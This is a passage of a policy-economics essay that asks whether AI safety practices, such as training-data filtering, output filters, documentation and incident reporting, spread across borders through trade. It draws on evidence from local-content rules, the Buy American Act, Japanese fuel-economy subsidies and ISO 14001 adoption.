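Removing dangerous material from the training data is an early fork. A developer that removes detailed instructions for growing pathogens to satisfy B would need a second training run to offer A a model that had learned from them. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, when the computing power used to train leading models was doubling about every six months. With *F* that high, the practice should reach every customer as long as the developer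 stays in B. The same goes for more robust training methods. Fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model, falls in between. A developer that teaches its model to refuse certain requests at this stage could keep two variants for much less than the cost of two models.

Filters around a model are a late fork, because the developer can run one that blocks requests about explosives for users in B and switch it off for everyone else. Tesla did something similar with its driver-assistance software. To meet a 2018 rule change, it used an update to cut back the software's functions in Europe and left cars elsewhere unchanged. Filters also have a non-negligible *D*, since they use computing power on every request and sometimes block harmless ones.

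Human review is expensive to extend for a different reason. It needs more staff as the number of users grows. Siegmann and Anderljung point to Facebook, which had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators according to a 2021 report. They expect that number to grow almost in proportion to users unless software can take over the work. If B required human reviewers to check a sample of a model's conversations for misuse, extending the practice to A might double the number of reviewers.

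A company can vary its documentation by country at little cost, but using the same documentation everywhere also costs little. Once it has described a model's accuracy and likely failures for European regulators, it can give the same document to customers elsewhere, and few will object. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expect documentation to spread. They also expect risk management systems to spread, since the costs are mostly fixed. They cite a study for the European Commission that put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. A large developer wouldn't leave a market over that amount, so *x* hardly matters for such practices.

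Duties to report incidents are probably the least likely to spread to other markets. A duty to report to the EU's AI Office doesn't require a company to tell anyone in Washington or Tokyo, so *F* is close to zero. *D* is more than the cost of sending a second copy, because the report could embarrass the company or help someone sue it. The company may still repair a fault in markets where it doesn't report it. Siegmann and Anderljung note that a company that discovers a fault in Europe may feel compelled to fix it everywhere, particularly if an American court would conclude that it had reason to know of the problem. They add that a company might instead separate its products so that a fault found in one has no bearing on the others.

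Their discussion of data-localisation laws, which require companies to store or process data inside a country, suggests another way sovereignty rules could matter. A company that has to run a separate system in B anyway has already paid much of the cost of a second version. If *F* falls from 15 to 5 in the worked example, the developer keeps two versions even though B has not excluded it from any contract. A European requirement for locally controlled servers could therefore lead a developer to use different filters and monitoring in Europe. It would have less effect on safety work done in training, since the company can run the same trained model on both sets of servers.

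### Predictions and events since 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of the AI Act would change products outside Europe, most likely those of large American companies. They were doubtful about AI for government use, because governments tend to buy from national or regional suppliers. They reasoned from the features of the industry, without measured values for *P*, *K*, *D* or *F*. In the same year, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels effect.

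Crum (2025) is more sceptical in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, arguing that AI applications lack the network effects of social media platforms, that users can switch models fairly easily, and that providers can easily tailor applications to each market. This is persuasive for applications, such as a hiring tool or a medical device with AI inside, but less so for the large models underneath them, where a separate version costs the most. The two accounts are compatible if safety practices built into the model spread while those added around it vary by country.

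There is little evidence of what companies have done. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, most commonly in the US. But a company can cite a law without changing its product, and according to the article, some American companies responded to earlier European digital rules by redesigning only their European services. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, describes a less direct route, in which companies there may have to meet European demands because a customer's contract, purchasing terms or audit clause requires it, even where it is unclear whether the Act applies. This pressure would end if European buyers stopped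 using African suppliers.

According to PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, the EU has also weakened the rules it might export, through a package of amendments to the AI Act before it had fully taken effect. The US has used trade pressure to push for looser rules too. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* reports that the US Commerce Secretary made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs conditional on further digital reforms. If B demands less, *K* falls and developers are more likely to stay, but they also have fewer safety practices to bring home.

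*Mid-Spring Self-Promotion* (2026), from the technology-law newsletter AI, Law, and Otter Things, argues that the AI Act has had less influence than the Commission expected, partly because other governments now push back against European models of regulation. It adds that the EU's drive for digital sovereignty will probably make this worse. This link to domestic preference is political and separate from lost sales. A government that sees its companies shut out of Europe may be less willing to copy European law, whatever its developers do.

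### How a preference could spread safety norms

A preference rule can also create reasons to adopt a practice, because it makes government contracts more valuable to the domestic companies that may still bid. Suppose A's government is now the one demanding the practice. *K* is still 60, *D* 10 and *F* 15, but *D* is now the cost of extending the practice to the developer's other customers at home and abroad. Complying costs 70, so the developer declines if foreign rivals hold its profit on government work down to 65. If a preference rule removes those rivals and the profit rises to 80, the developer accepts. Its foreign customers then get the safer model too, because one version costs less than two.

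According to Crum, governments are the main customers for many large-scale AI applications, including military ones, and can gain considerable leverage over how developers build them. Companies that meet a government's requirements may then help spread them. Bradford describes how European companies that had paid to meet strict common standards wanted other countries to adopt them too, so that foreign rivals would bear the same costs. An American developer that had to pay for extensive testing to win federal contracts would have a similar reason to lobby for testing rules in Britain or Japan.

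A preference rule can change a supplier's practices only if the supplier earns enough of its revenue from the government. Ing and Zhang, in *Quantifying the Impacts of Local Content Requirements*, model a comparable choice for Indonesian manufacturers. Indonesia's state-dominated oil and gas sector favours suppliers that meet a minimum local content, and others pay a 15% fee on what they sell to it. A manufacturer that complies has to use costlier inputs for everything it makes, so compliance pays only if oil and gas provide a large enough share of its revenue. In a simulation based on 2012 data, only 95 of the 1,415 firms that fell short of the minimum chose to comply, and the other 1,320 accepted the fee. An AI developer that earns 3% of its revenue from its government would probably also refuse a demand to retrain its model, though it might well agree to write better documentation.

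A domestic preference should also be compared with writing the same safety requirement into contracts open to everyone. If the government offered all bidders enough to cover the cost, foreign developers would adopt the practice too, and the norm would spread across the border at once. The preference helps only where the government won't pay openly for safety but will pay indirectly, through the higher prices that come with less competition. It also weakens the government's bargaining position, because a ministry allowed to buy from only two developers can't easily walk away when both refuse a term. And if other governments respond with preferences of their own, the developer is less likely to use the practice abroad.

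A different argument for preference rules is that they produce variety. Crum draws on experimentalist governance, a theory in which jurisdictions facing an uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another's results and copy what works. The theory concerns governments, but it could extend to developers. If four countries each supported their own developer, one developer might concentrate on filtering training data and another on monitoring models in use, and the results would show which method worked better.

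The benefit of variety depends on how much the developers share. Suppose one large developer serving four countries has a 20% chance of finding a good way to detect deception in its models, and all four countries benefit if it succeeds. Four smaller national developers, each with less money, might have a 10% chance each. A given country then has a 10% chance that its own developer succeeds and a further 24% chance that only a foreign one does. With these invented numbers, the divided market does better only if a foreign success reaches the country at least 41% of the time. The comparison is also too favorable to the divided market, since an open one already has several competing developers. Experimentalist governance assumes that participants monitor each other's results, and rules that keep test methods and incident reports inside one government make that harder.

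### What the model leaves out

The model counts reputation only through its effect on sales. A company that protects Europeans from a known danger but leaves Americans exposed may also have trouble with journalists and its own staff. Liability similarly makes it riskier to sell a less safe version at home, but it can also make a company reluctant to look for faults or write them down. Both pressures are strongest when outsiders can see that there are two versions.

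The model also leaves out staff who take their methods with them when they change employers. This omission makes it overstate the harm from a closed market.

Competition between developers could change the result in either direction. If a safety test delays a release by two months and rivals don't wait, the lost sales make *D* much larger. A preference rule might reduce this pressure by sheltering a national developer from foreign rivals, or increase it if the government expects that developer to catch up quickly. Siegmann and Anderljung add that a few large companies can coordinate more easily than many small ones, for example by all applying the stricter standard worldwide so that none is at a disadvantage.

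Applying the model to real rules requires knowing how much a developer's foreign profit matters to it, how much of that profit the rules remove, and whether private buyers follow the government. *D* and *F* are harder to measure, because companies rarely publish what a second version would cost them. Researchers can instead look at what companies sell in different countries after one country changes its rules, as a study of Japanese fuel-economy policy did for cars.

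## Studies of whether local-content rules divide markets

Economists have decades of customs and contract records for older industries, so they can study how much foreign business a preference rule removes more easily there than in AI. Rules that bind every buyer in a country can displace a large share of imports, at least in simulations, but those that bind only the government displace far less, even when they almost end its foreign purchases.

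### Simulated losses of trade

The best-known figures come from a 2015 study by Stone, Messent and Flaig for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They modelled the world economy to estimate how trade would change if firms obeyed a set of local-content requirements. According to Yang's *Local content requirements reduce world trade, says OECD*, a newspaper report on the study, they examined 138 requirements but modelled only 8% of those that governments had adopted since the 2008 financial crisis and still enforced. In the model, world imports fell by $12 billion and world exports by $11 billion, with declines in every region.

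The OECD's policy brief *Local content requirements* (2019) puts the lost trade at $23 billion, but this counts most lost shipments twice, because one country's import is another's export. Counted once, the loss was about $12 billion, less than 0.1% of world trade in goods, which exceeded $15 trillion in 2015. Including the requirements left out of the estimate would presumably raise it, but perhaps not twelvefold, because many of them were too vague or too small to model. According to the OECD's web page of the same name, parts and other intermediate goods made up 80% of the disrupted trade.

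*Modelling Local Content Requirements*, by Stone, Flaig and Van Tongeren, follows many trade models in treating domestic and foreign goods as imperfect substitutes, with buyers dividing their spending according to price. A local-content requirement reserves part of that spending for domestic suppliers. They sell *D* + *L*, where *D* is what they sell in competition with imports and *L* is the extra amount buyers need to reach the required share. If a carmaker gets 40% of its parts at home and the law requires 50%, domestic suppliers sell it the extra 10% whatever they charge. If it already gets 60% at home, *L* is zero and the rule has no effect.

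They apply this to a 2010 Russian policy that offered carmakers duty-free imports if 60% of their components were local by 2020. In the model's data, the share was 5%. Meeting the requirement cuts the carmakers' use of imported components by 38% and raises the price of Russian ones by 16%. Russian motor vehicle output grows by 19%, but most other industries shrink as workers and capital move into car production, and GDP falls by 0.05%.

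Foreign suppliers lose sales in Russia and in countries without such a rule. Russian component makers, who now earn more at home, cut their export prices by 17%. Their sales to Kazakhstan rise by 63%, while American and EU sales there fall by about 29%. This result depends on the assumption that competition forces protected firms to pass their extra domestic earnings on to foreign customers. If they kept the money as profit, they would take less business from other exporters.

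Flaig and Stone updated the work in a chapter of Ing and Grossman's *Local Content Requirements* (2024). They considered more than 565 measures and modelled seven. To be modelled, a measure had to name an industry and a definite restriction, affect enough trade to register in a model of the whole economy, and demand more local content than buyers already used. The table gives some of their estimates.

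| Rule and product | Buyers it binds | Change in government imports | Change in the country's total imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, motor vehicles | All buyers | −16% | −68% |
| Brazil, electrical equipment for 4G networks | Telecoms operators | 0% | −0.7% |
| Saudi Arabia, pharmaceuticals | Government agencies | −83% | −2.3% |
| US transport grants, motor vehicles | Public projects that receive federal grants | −64% | 0.0% |

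Price preferences followed the same pattern. Brazil let public buyers pay between 9% and 25% extra for certain domestic goods, including computers and aircraft. In the model, the preference reduces government imports of those goods by 5% to 25% but has no visible effect on the country's total.

Part of the reason is that government purchases in the model's data look too small. The Saudi figures imply that public agencies bought only about 3% of the country's imported medicines. American government purchases of transport equipment and services are only 0.002% of GDP in the data, or a few hundred million dollars. The federal government actually spends more than $100 billion a year on manufactured goods, and more of that on aircraft than on anything else. With realistic figures, the purchasing rules would have larger effects on total imports in the model.

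These simulations also assume that every firm complies, so they estimate how far a rule would divide a market without testing whether firms obey it.

### The Buy American Act in federal contracts

Bombardini, Gonzalez-Lira and colleagues (2024), in *The Increasing Cost of Buying American*, got around poor data on government purchases by using federal contract records from 2001 onward, which cover more than 600,000 suppliers. In 2014, suppliers based abroad received 2.8% of federal spending on manufactured goods, while imports made up 27.6% of the manufactured goods used nationwide.

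The true gap is probably smaller. The 2.8% counts only contracts with firms located abroad, so Japanese printers that an agency bought from an American dealer would count as domestic. The 27.6% comes from trade statistics, which would count the same printers as imports.

The gap may also arise because officials favour familiar American suppliers or because foreign firms struggle with federal procedures, regardless of the Buy American Act. To separate these effects from the Act's, Bombardini and colleagues use its exemption for goods that agencies buy for use abroad. They compare how American agencies in the EU and EU buyers in general divide their spending between EU and American suppliers. If the American agencies spend a larger share on American goods, the difference should reflect a general home bias, since the Act doesn't cover those purchases.

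Bombardini and colleagues estimate that home bias and the Act together reduce government imports by 96% in an average manufacturing industry, and that the Act alone reduces them by at least 89%. Suppose private buyers spend $40 on foreign goods for every $100 they spend on domestic ones. Home bias would lower the government's figure to about $14, and the Act would lower it further, to less than $2. However, they calculate the Act's share by elimination, without comparing purchases before and after a change in the law. That share could therefore include anything else that discourages foreign suppliers from selling to US agencies but not to agencies abroad.

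The Act's exceptions are fairly generous on paper. An agency can get a waiver to buy foreign goods if domestic ones are unavailable or unreasonably expensive, or if the foreign goods come from a partner country under the Trade Agreements Act. Suppliers based abroad still won little business, which suggests that legal access doesn't guarantee allies many sales. One reason may be that suppliers must certify where their products come from and rivals can challenge a purchase.

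Yet more than eighty years after Congress passed the Act, over a quarter of the country's manufactured goods still came from abroad. Federal purchases were too small to divide the wider market, making up less than 1% of manufacturing revenue in most local labour markets in 2001.

Bombardini and colleagues also put their estimates into a trade model and calculate that removing the restrictions on finished goods would eliminate about 100,000 manufacturing jobs, or about 50,000 if home bias remained. Keeping each job costs the public between $111,500 and $137,700, mainly because protection makes government purchases more expensive. The US is also raising the minimum share of American components from 50% to 75% by 2029, which Bombardini and colleagues expect to add 41,300 manufacturing jobs at $154,000 to $237,800 each. These jobs cost more partly because the newly protected industries spend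 less of their revenue on labour. In 2014 the 50% minimum constrained only one industry, computers and electronics, which got more than half of its components from abroad.

The researchers found little sign that the Act works as industrial policy. Protection can be beneficial in industries that become more productive as they grow, but the Act's barriers are no higher in those industries than in others. Even if the government rearranged the barriers to favor those industries, welfare would rise by only $3.69 per person.

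### Home bias without a rule

Studies that rely on national accounts reach very different results. Bombardini and colleagues report that Mulabdic and Rotunno (2022) put the import share of American government purchases of goods at 1.05 times the private share, which would mean no home bias. They trace the discrepancy to the underlying tables. Customs data generally don't record who will use an imported product, so statisticians assume that the government and private buyers import the same share of each type of good. The tables can therefore show whether a government buys more of the types of goods that countries tend to make at home, but not whether it avoids foreign suppliers.

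Contract records from Europe show that public buyers tend to avoid foreign suppliers, even though EU buyers in principle face no barriers to choosing one from another member state. Bombardini and colleagues cite Herz and Varela-Irimia (2020), who found that national borders affect who wins public contracts within the EU, and García-Santana and Santamaría (2023), who found strong home bias even between regions of the same country. Familiarity, language and local politics could all contribute to this bias.

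It is easy to overestimate the effect of a new preference rule when governments already favor domestic suppliers. If a French ministry would have bought from a French AI developer anyway, requiring it to do so doesn't divide the market further. A low foreign share of government AI contracts would therefore be weak evidence that a rule had worked, unless the share fell after the rule took effect and didn't fall in similar countries without one.

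### When firms ignore the rule

Carmakers in North America can choose whether to meet a content rule. Under NAFTA, the trade agreement between the US, Canada and Mexico, a car could cross their borders duty-free if at least 62.5% of its value came from the region. The agreement that replaced it in 2020 raised the minimum to 75% in stages. A company that falls short can still sell the car by paying the ordinary tariff, which was 2.5% for cars entering the US at the time.

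In Ing and Grossman's book, Head, Mayer and Melitz model how a company chooses between meeting a regional-content rule and paying a tariff. The company complies if the extra cost of regional parts is less than the tariff it would save. A 2.5% tariff on a $30,000 car is $750, so if a stricter rule would add $1,000 to the cost of parts, the company does better to pay the tariff. It then has no reason to keep buying regional parts that cost more than foreign ones, so raising the required share can reduce the amount of regional content. They call this a Laffer curve, after the idea that above a certain rate, raising a tax further brings in less money.

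Trade records suggest that some companies opted out. In 2019, 99.4% of cars shipped from Mexico to the US used the duty-free rate. By 2021, when the minimum local content had reached 69%, that share had fallen to 86.8%. For light trucks, which faced a 25% tariff without the duty-free rate, it fell only from 100% to 99.8%. The content rule may not explain the whole drop for cars, because the new agreement also required part of each car's content to be made by workers paid at least $16 an hour, about four times the typical wage in Mexican car factories. But duty-free use also fell from 97.3% to 86.3% for American cars entering Canada, where the wage rule is a less obvious explanation.

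Head and colleagues estimate that the increase to 75% raises employment in parts factories by only 2.3%. The gain would be about 20% if every carmaker complied. Parts employment would fall at the 85% minimum that American negotiators first wanted. These estimates come from a model based mostly on where companies bought engines and transmissions in 2018, but the mechanism is simple enough to be plausible elsewhere.

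Vadila and Christian, also in Ing and Grossman, ran a broader test using Indonesia's actual trade flows. They identified 740 products that came under local-content rules between 2004 and 2020, about 8% of all products, and compared each product's trade in the five years after a rule with the trade of products that had no such rule. Exports grew more slowly, particularly for manufactured goods. Imports rose relative to the other products, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show the fall in imports that would indicate a divided market. The rules may have been weak, or the government may have chosen products whose imports were already rising, which would hide any reduction the rules caused.

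Buyers can also avoid a rule by choosing products that its definitions leave out. India's national solar programme, which began in 2010, at first required Indian-made panels only for projects that used crystalline silicon, the standard technology. It exempted thin-film panels, and many project developers imported those. The rule changed which foreign technology India bought as well as how much it bought at home. An AI rule that treats fully open and open-weight models differently could similarly change which foreign models buyers choose.

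### Whether protection built competitive industries

China's wind-turbine industry is probably the best example of a local-content rule succeeding. From 2005 to 2009, China required new wind farms to have 70% local content. During those years, Chinese manufacturers went from supplying a minority of new turbines to supplying most of them, and several now rank among the world's largest. Foreign manufacturers such as Vestas and Gamesa complied by opening factories in China but still lost market share.

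It's hard to say how much the rule contributed. China was also expanding wind power extremely quickly, with heavy state support, and its manufacturers licensed foreign designs. They could have overtaken foreign companies in a market that large even without the rule, although it probably hastened the move of component production to China. Most of their sales have been in China, so their size is an imperfect measure of how competitive they are internationally.

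Evidence from Chinese industry as a whole is weaker. Cai and Wang, in another chapter of Ing and Grossman, calculate that the Chinese share of the value in China's exports rose from 64.6% in 2007 to 69.9% in 2017. They conclude that local-content policies didn't seem to play a significant part in the rise, though their method can't test for causes. Flaig and Stone cite a 2022 study that found such policies had no positive effect on technology development in renewable energy in Kenya.

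In simulations, growth caused by a subsidy can also look like the effect of a content rule. Argentina gave carmakers a tax credit if they used enough local content. In Flaig and Stone's model, this policy increases the country's motor vehicle production by 39% and its motor vehicle exports by about half. But the content requirement itself raises carmakers' costs, and the growth comes from the tax credit, which Flaig and Stone set at 10% of sales. Households pay for the credit through higher taxes.

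There is still a reasonable theoretical case for temporary protection. Stone and colleagues note that local-content rules seem beneficial where learning, the spread of knowledge between firms, and economies of scale matter a great deal. AI development fits that description fairly well. But protection is difficult to end once the industry has learned what it needs to. According to the Hinrich Foundation's *The prevalence and persistence of local content protectionism*, some measures last for decades, long after the industries they supported have matured.

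### From manufactured goods to AI

The Buy American Act is only a rough guide to AI, because it exempts commercial information technology and doesn't apply to services. If an AI purchasing rule worked similarly, it would nearly close the government market to foreign suppliers and leave most of the private market open. But the effect could spread further into the private market than it does with goods. A manufacturer can put American parts in an army truck and foreign parts in a commercial one, while a contractor that doesn't want to run two AI systems may drop the foreign one for its private clients too.

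Markets are also more likely to divide because AI has no simple parts list. Under a 75% local-content rule, foreign suppliers can still provide a quarter of a car. But a government that can't say what percentage of a language model is American may instead use tests of origin or control, as GSA did, which a developer either passes or fails.

A control test is particularly hard to satisfy through investment. Vestas could comply with China's content rule by building factories there, but Mistral couldn't become an American company by opening a data centre in Texas. An American developer, however, meets an American ownership test without changing its product, whereas carmakers opted out of the North American content rule because compliance would have raised their costs. Governments can therefore make a control test strict without driving away their own suppliers, a risk that limits how strict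 content rules can be.

High fixed costs make division less likely, especially in small countries. Suppose it costs $600 million to develop a good model. With 100 million paying users, that comes to $6 each, but a country with 3 million users would need $200 from each. Its government could pay, accept a worse model or adapt an open one from abroad. Adapting an open model would be much cheaper, and it would leave the country dependent on foreign developers for most of the safety work done in training.

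Fixed costs could make protection more attractive in large economies, which have enough users to support their own developers behind a barrier. In the simulation of Russia's rule, protected car parts became more expensive because suppliers had to draw workers and capital from other industries. A protected AI developer could instead spread its development costs over more customers and charge each less, although it would have less reason to do so without foreign competition.

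## Studies of whether trade carries standards between countries

If a domestic-preference rule divides a market, its effect on safety norms depends on how much those norms relied on trade to spread. Researchers have studied whether trade spreads environmental standards, mostly in the car industry. Many of these studies start from the California effect, which the political scientist David Vogel described in *Trading Up* (1995). When California tightened its exhaust limits, carmakers redesigned their cars to keep selling there, and other American states soon adopted similar limits.

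Vogel argues that exporters first change their products to stay in a strict market. Then, once they have the technology, they lobby their own governments for the same standard, because it puts rivals without the technology at a disadvantage. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, gives an example from the 1970s. After a 1970 American law called for a 90% cut in exhaust emissions from new cars, Germany and the UK, Europe's two large car exporters, proposed that Europe adopt the same limits. France, which sold few cars in the US, vetoed the proposal.

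A cleaner car or a safer AI model can reach foreign customers even if their government never changes its law.

### A Japanese subsidy and the cars Americans bought

*Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026) provides the best test of the first step. From 2009, the Japanese government paid people about $700 to $1,500 for buying a new car whose fuel economy beat a target for its weight. That was 5% to 10% of the price of an average new car, so carmakers had a strong reason to make their models qualify. The government later replaced the payment with a tax exemption, which lasted at least until 2019, when the study's data end.

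To see whether the subsidy changed cars in the US, Ito and colleagues compared 94 models that Japanese companies sold in both countries with 42 that they sold in the US but not in Japan. The subsidy gave the companies a reason to improve only the first group. Fuel economy in the two groups had followed similar trends from 2003 to 2009, so if the first group improved faster after that, the subsidy is a likely explanation.

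The American versions did improve faster, and Ito and colleagues estimate that the subsidy raised their fuel economy by 8.65% (95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 14%). Part of the gain took years to appear, because carmakers make major changes to a model only every few years. A similar comparison in Germany gives an increase of about 8%. The estimates for India are larger but vary a lot with the method.

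The two groups of cars weren't very alike in 2008. Models sold in both countries averaged 25.7 miles per gallon, while those sold only in the US, which tended to be bigger and heavier, averaged 18.9. The US also tightened its own fuel-economy rules from 2012, which could have affected large and small vehicles differently. But when Ito and colleagues allow for separate trends by company, weight, wheelbase and body style, the estimate stays between about 7% and 11%.

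American carmakers are a useful check because they sold so few cars in Japan that they had little reason to redesign a model for the subsidy. Ito and colleagues report no significant effect on the American companies' models, but in the version with the most controls, the models sold in both countries fell behind the companies' other models by about 6.6%, which is statistically significant. A spillover from the subsidy would have had the opposite effect, so internationally sold cars can differ from other models for unrelated reasons, and by nearly as much as the main result. When Ito and colleagues subtract the American pattern from the Japanese one, the estimated spillover rises to between 10% and 15%. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly certain, but its size is less certain.

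The effect in Japan is harder to measure because every car there was potentially eligible. Ito and colleagues compare the Japanese versions of the 94 models with the 42 models sold only in America, and estimate an improvement of 25.2%. The confidence interval is very wide, from about zero to 57%. If the point estimates are right, about a third of the improvement in Japan carried over to the US (8.65 / 25.2 = 0.34).

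This partial improvement still saved more carbon in the US than the full one did in Japan. The affected models sold about 5.4 million cars in the US and 2.1 million in Japan, and each car was driven about 11,200 miles a year in the US, compared with 3,200 in Japan. The annual saving was about 1.49 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the US and 0.34 million in Japan, making the total 5.42 times Japan's saving alone. That multiple falls to 4.04 in a fuller model where every carmaker can respond to its rivals.

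For safety norms, the share that carries over is more informative than the carbon figure, which depends heavily on American driving habits. But the number of people who use a product abroad matters for AI too, because a weaker version of a safeguard could prevent more harm in a large foreign market than the full version prevents at home.

The fuller model also estimates that other cars sold in the US, with no direct link to the subsidy, used 2.2% less fuel than they would have without it, because their makers had to compete with the improved cars. This effect depends on buyers caring about fuel economy, which they did, Americans slightly more than Japanese. Competition could spread an AI safeguard in the same way if customers wanted it, for example because it kept their data from leaking. It would do less to spread a safeguard that customers notice only when the model refuses a request.

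### Shared factories and separate versions

The size of the spillover varied between models, and this variation is the most informative finding about what might happen in AI. Ito and colleagues estimate that the spillover was about 7 percentage points larger for a model built entirely in one location than for one with only half its production there. That difference is almost as large as the average effect, though it is only marginally significant.

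Ito and colleagues also examined how much the Japanese and American versions of a model already differed in fuel economy in 2009. For every additional 10% gap, the spillover was about 2 percentage points smaller. The statistical evidence for this pattern is stronger, and both patterns hold when tested together.

Their explanation is that the two versions share engineering costs. In their model, the cost of redesigning a car includes a term γ*ef*, where *e* is its fuel economy in Japan and *f* its fuel economy in the US. They estimate that γ is negative, so each improvement to the Japanese version makes it cheaper to improve the American one. The saving is larger for cars that a company builds in one place. Carmakers face the same choice between one version and two as in the earlier model, and these estimates are evidence that the cost of keeping versions apart affects what foreign customers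 get.

Company-wide learning can't easily explain the result. If engineers had applied lessons from the subsidised cars to everything they designed, the 42 models sold only in the US would have improved too, and the comparison would have shown little difference. Any such learning would be in addition to the 8.65%. The same would be true of an AI company whose safety team applies lessons from one model to the next.

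Japan's car market also shows that a country can export a standard while buying mostly from its own companies. Japanese carmakers sold about 80% of the new cars in Japan in 2012, a share that might satisfy a government with a strong preference for domestic cars. The fuel-economy gains still reached the US because the Japanese companies sold cars there. Japan accounted for only 15% to 20% of worldwide sales for most of the big Japanese carmakers, but that was enough to make them redesign their models.

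The effect therefore depends on which country closes its market. If the country with the stricter standard closes its market, foreign developers are in the same position as the American carmakers, but its own developers can still take the practice abroad. If the country with the looser standard closes its market, the safer product can't get in. A strict American preference, for example, would stop European developers from bringing their practices to American buyers.

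A ban limited to public contracts might change little. A developer that made 20% of its sales in a foreign country and lost a tenth of those sales would still make 18% there, about the share that the large Japanese carmakers made in Japan.

### When laws follow exports

A separate set of studies examines the second step of the California effect, from redesigned products to new laws. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, studied car emission limits in up to 147 developing countries. They graded each country from 0, for no limits or very weak ones, to 4, for limits equal to those the EU introduced in 2005. To measure each country's exports to strict markets, they multiplied the value of its car and parts exports to each partner by the partner's grade and added up the results.

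Countries that exported more to strict markets had stricter limits themselves. In a model covering the 112 countries with data on the number of cars, a one-standard-deviation increase in the export measure raised the odds of a stricter standard by 90.2%. Odds differ from probabilities, so a country with a 50% chance of having a stricter standard would move to about 66%, and one with a 10% chance to about 17%.

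A comparison between countries in a single year can mislead, since countries that export many cars differ from others in many ways. Perkins and Neumayer therefore also followed countries from 1993 to 2008 and looked only at changes within each one. The export result held. When a country's exports to strict markets grew, or those markets became stricter, its own limits tended to be stricter the following year. This doesn't prove that exports caused the stricter limits, because a government that wants to build up a car export industry might promote exports and raise standards as part of the same plan.

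Foreign investment had a weaker link to emission limits. In the comparison between countries, an increase of one standard deviation in foreign investment in the car industry raised the odds of a stricter standard by 44.7%, but this result was no longer significant once Perkins and Neumayer controlled for general openness to trade and investment. The link did not appear in the analysis over time, but they put little weight on this because they had to fill many gaps in the investment data with zeros.

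Overall openness to trade made no detectable difference in either analysis, but selling cars to places with strict car rules did. This matters because a domestic-preference rule for AI could cut off the trade that carries AI standards without much effect on a country's total trade.

Saikawa reached a similar result for an earlier period, using data on 129 countries from 1980 to 2000. Governments were more likely to adopt their first comprehensive emission limits if a larger share of their car exports went to countries that already had them. Firms that faced more competition in their export markets also seem to have pushed for limits, since cleaner engines helped them stand out. Apart from trade, governments that belonged to more international environmental organisations were also more likely to adopt limits.

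Saikawa adds that no country in the data ever repealed its emission limits. This suggests that the California effect may not reverse when trade falls, although none of these studies covers a country that stopped trading. If a preference rule cut AI trade, norms that had already spread would probably last for a while, and the main loss would be the spread of future norms. The EU's early amendments to its AI Act suggest, though, that AI rules could be less durable than emission limits.

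### A management standard instead of a product

Many AI safety practices are procedures that customers never see, unlike a cleaner engine, which is part of the car they buy. The closest environmental equivalent is ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment. Under it, a company sets goals, assigns responsibilities and checks its own progress. Potoski and Prakash, in *Regulatory Convergence in Nongovernmental Regimes?*, contrast this process-based standard with public regulation based on outcomes. A company can be certified without reducing its pollution to any particular level.

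Trade seems to spread this kind of standard too. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries for seven years and found that trade encouraged companies to adopt ISO 14001 if their country's main export markets had already adopted it. A factory owner whose best customers are certified has a reason to get certified too.

In *Investing Up*, a separate study of 98 countries between 1996 and 2002, Prakash and Potoski (2007) found that foreign investment had a similar effect, but only when it came from countries where ISO 14001 was already common. The total amount of investment didn't matter. They point out that investment can therefore keep countries' practices different, because a country whose investors come from places with few certified companies may fall further behind. By the same logic, a preference rule that replaced careful foreign AI developers with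 careless ones, foreign or domestic, would do more harm than one that only reduced the number of foreign developers.

The research on ISO 14001 probably overstates the effect of exports on adoption. Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2021), in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, pooled twenty years of published studies and found substantial publication bias, which means that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that don't. An effect remained after they corrected for this, which supports the direction of the earlier findings but is a reason to distrust the size of any single estimate. The studies of car emissions could well have the same problem.

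A certificate also doesn't guarantee better performance. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the effectiveness of ISO 14001 depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. Perkins and Neumayer, summarising other research, say that voluntary environmental codes typically do little or nothing for the environment. Trade may therefore spread certification to a management standard more reliably than it spreads the standard's benefits.

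### Evidence that institutions matter more

Some studies find that trade does little to spread standards between countries and that shared institutions account for most of the spread. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, tracked 40 environmental policies in 24 industrialised countries, mostly European but including the US and Japan, from 1970 to 2000. The average policy was in force in 11% of the countries in 1970 and 78% in 2000. To find out why, they measured how similar the policies of each of the 276 pairs of countries became in each decade.

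The standards of pairs of countries that traded more with each other did not converge significantly faster. They did converge faster if both countries joined international institutions that could bind members to common rules, and EU membership also had a positive effect. Belonging to the same institutions helped even when no binding rule was involved, apparently because officials met regularly and copied one another. For example, Hungary adopted Germany's strict limits on heavy metals in industrial waste water, although no international law required it to.

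These results deserve a lot of weight because the sample resembles the group of allied AI developers much more closely than a sample of developing countries does. But Holzinger and colleagues used a crude measure of trade, the total between two countries, which counted wine and steel as much as cars and didn't distinguish between strict and lax partners. Perkins and Neumayer criticise earlier studies for this kind of aggregation, and their own finding that general openness had no effect suggests that a broad measure could easily miss the California effect.

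Trade may work through the institutions. The EU harmonised many environmental rules to keep its common market working, so some of what looks like an effect of membership may ultimately come from trade. The evidence for this is mixed. When Holzinger and colleagues left institutions out of the analysis, trade between two countries still had no effect. An index of economic openness did have an effect, but it disappeared once they added institutions. In a later study of 24 countries between 1970 and 2005, Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) found that standards rose and that governments looked for common international rules when competition was imminent.

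If that is how it works, governments that buy mostly domestic AI may have less reason to negotiate common safety rules, because fewer of their companies would complain about unequal burdens abroad. The effect would be slow, because existing institutions can keep working for years after trade declines.
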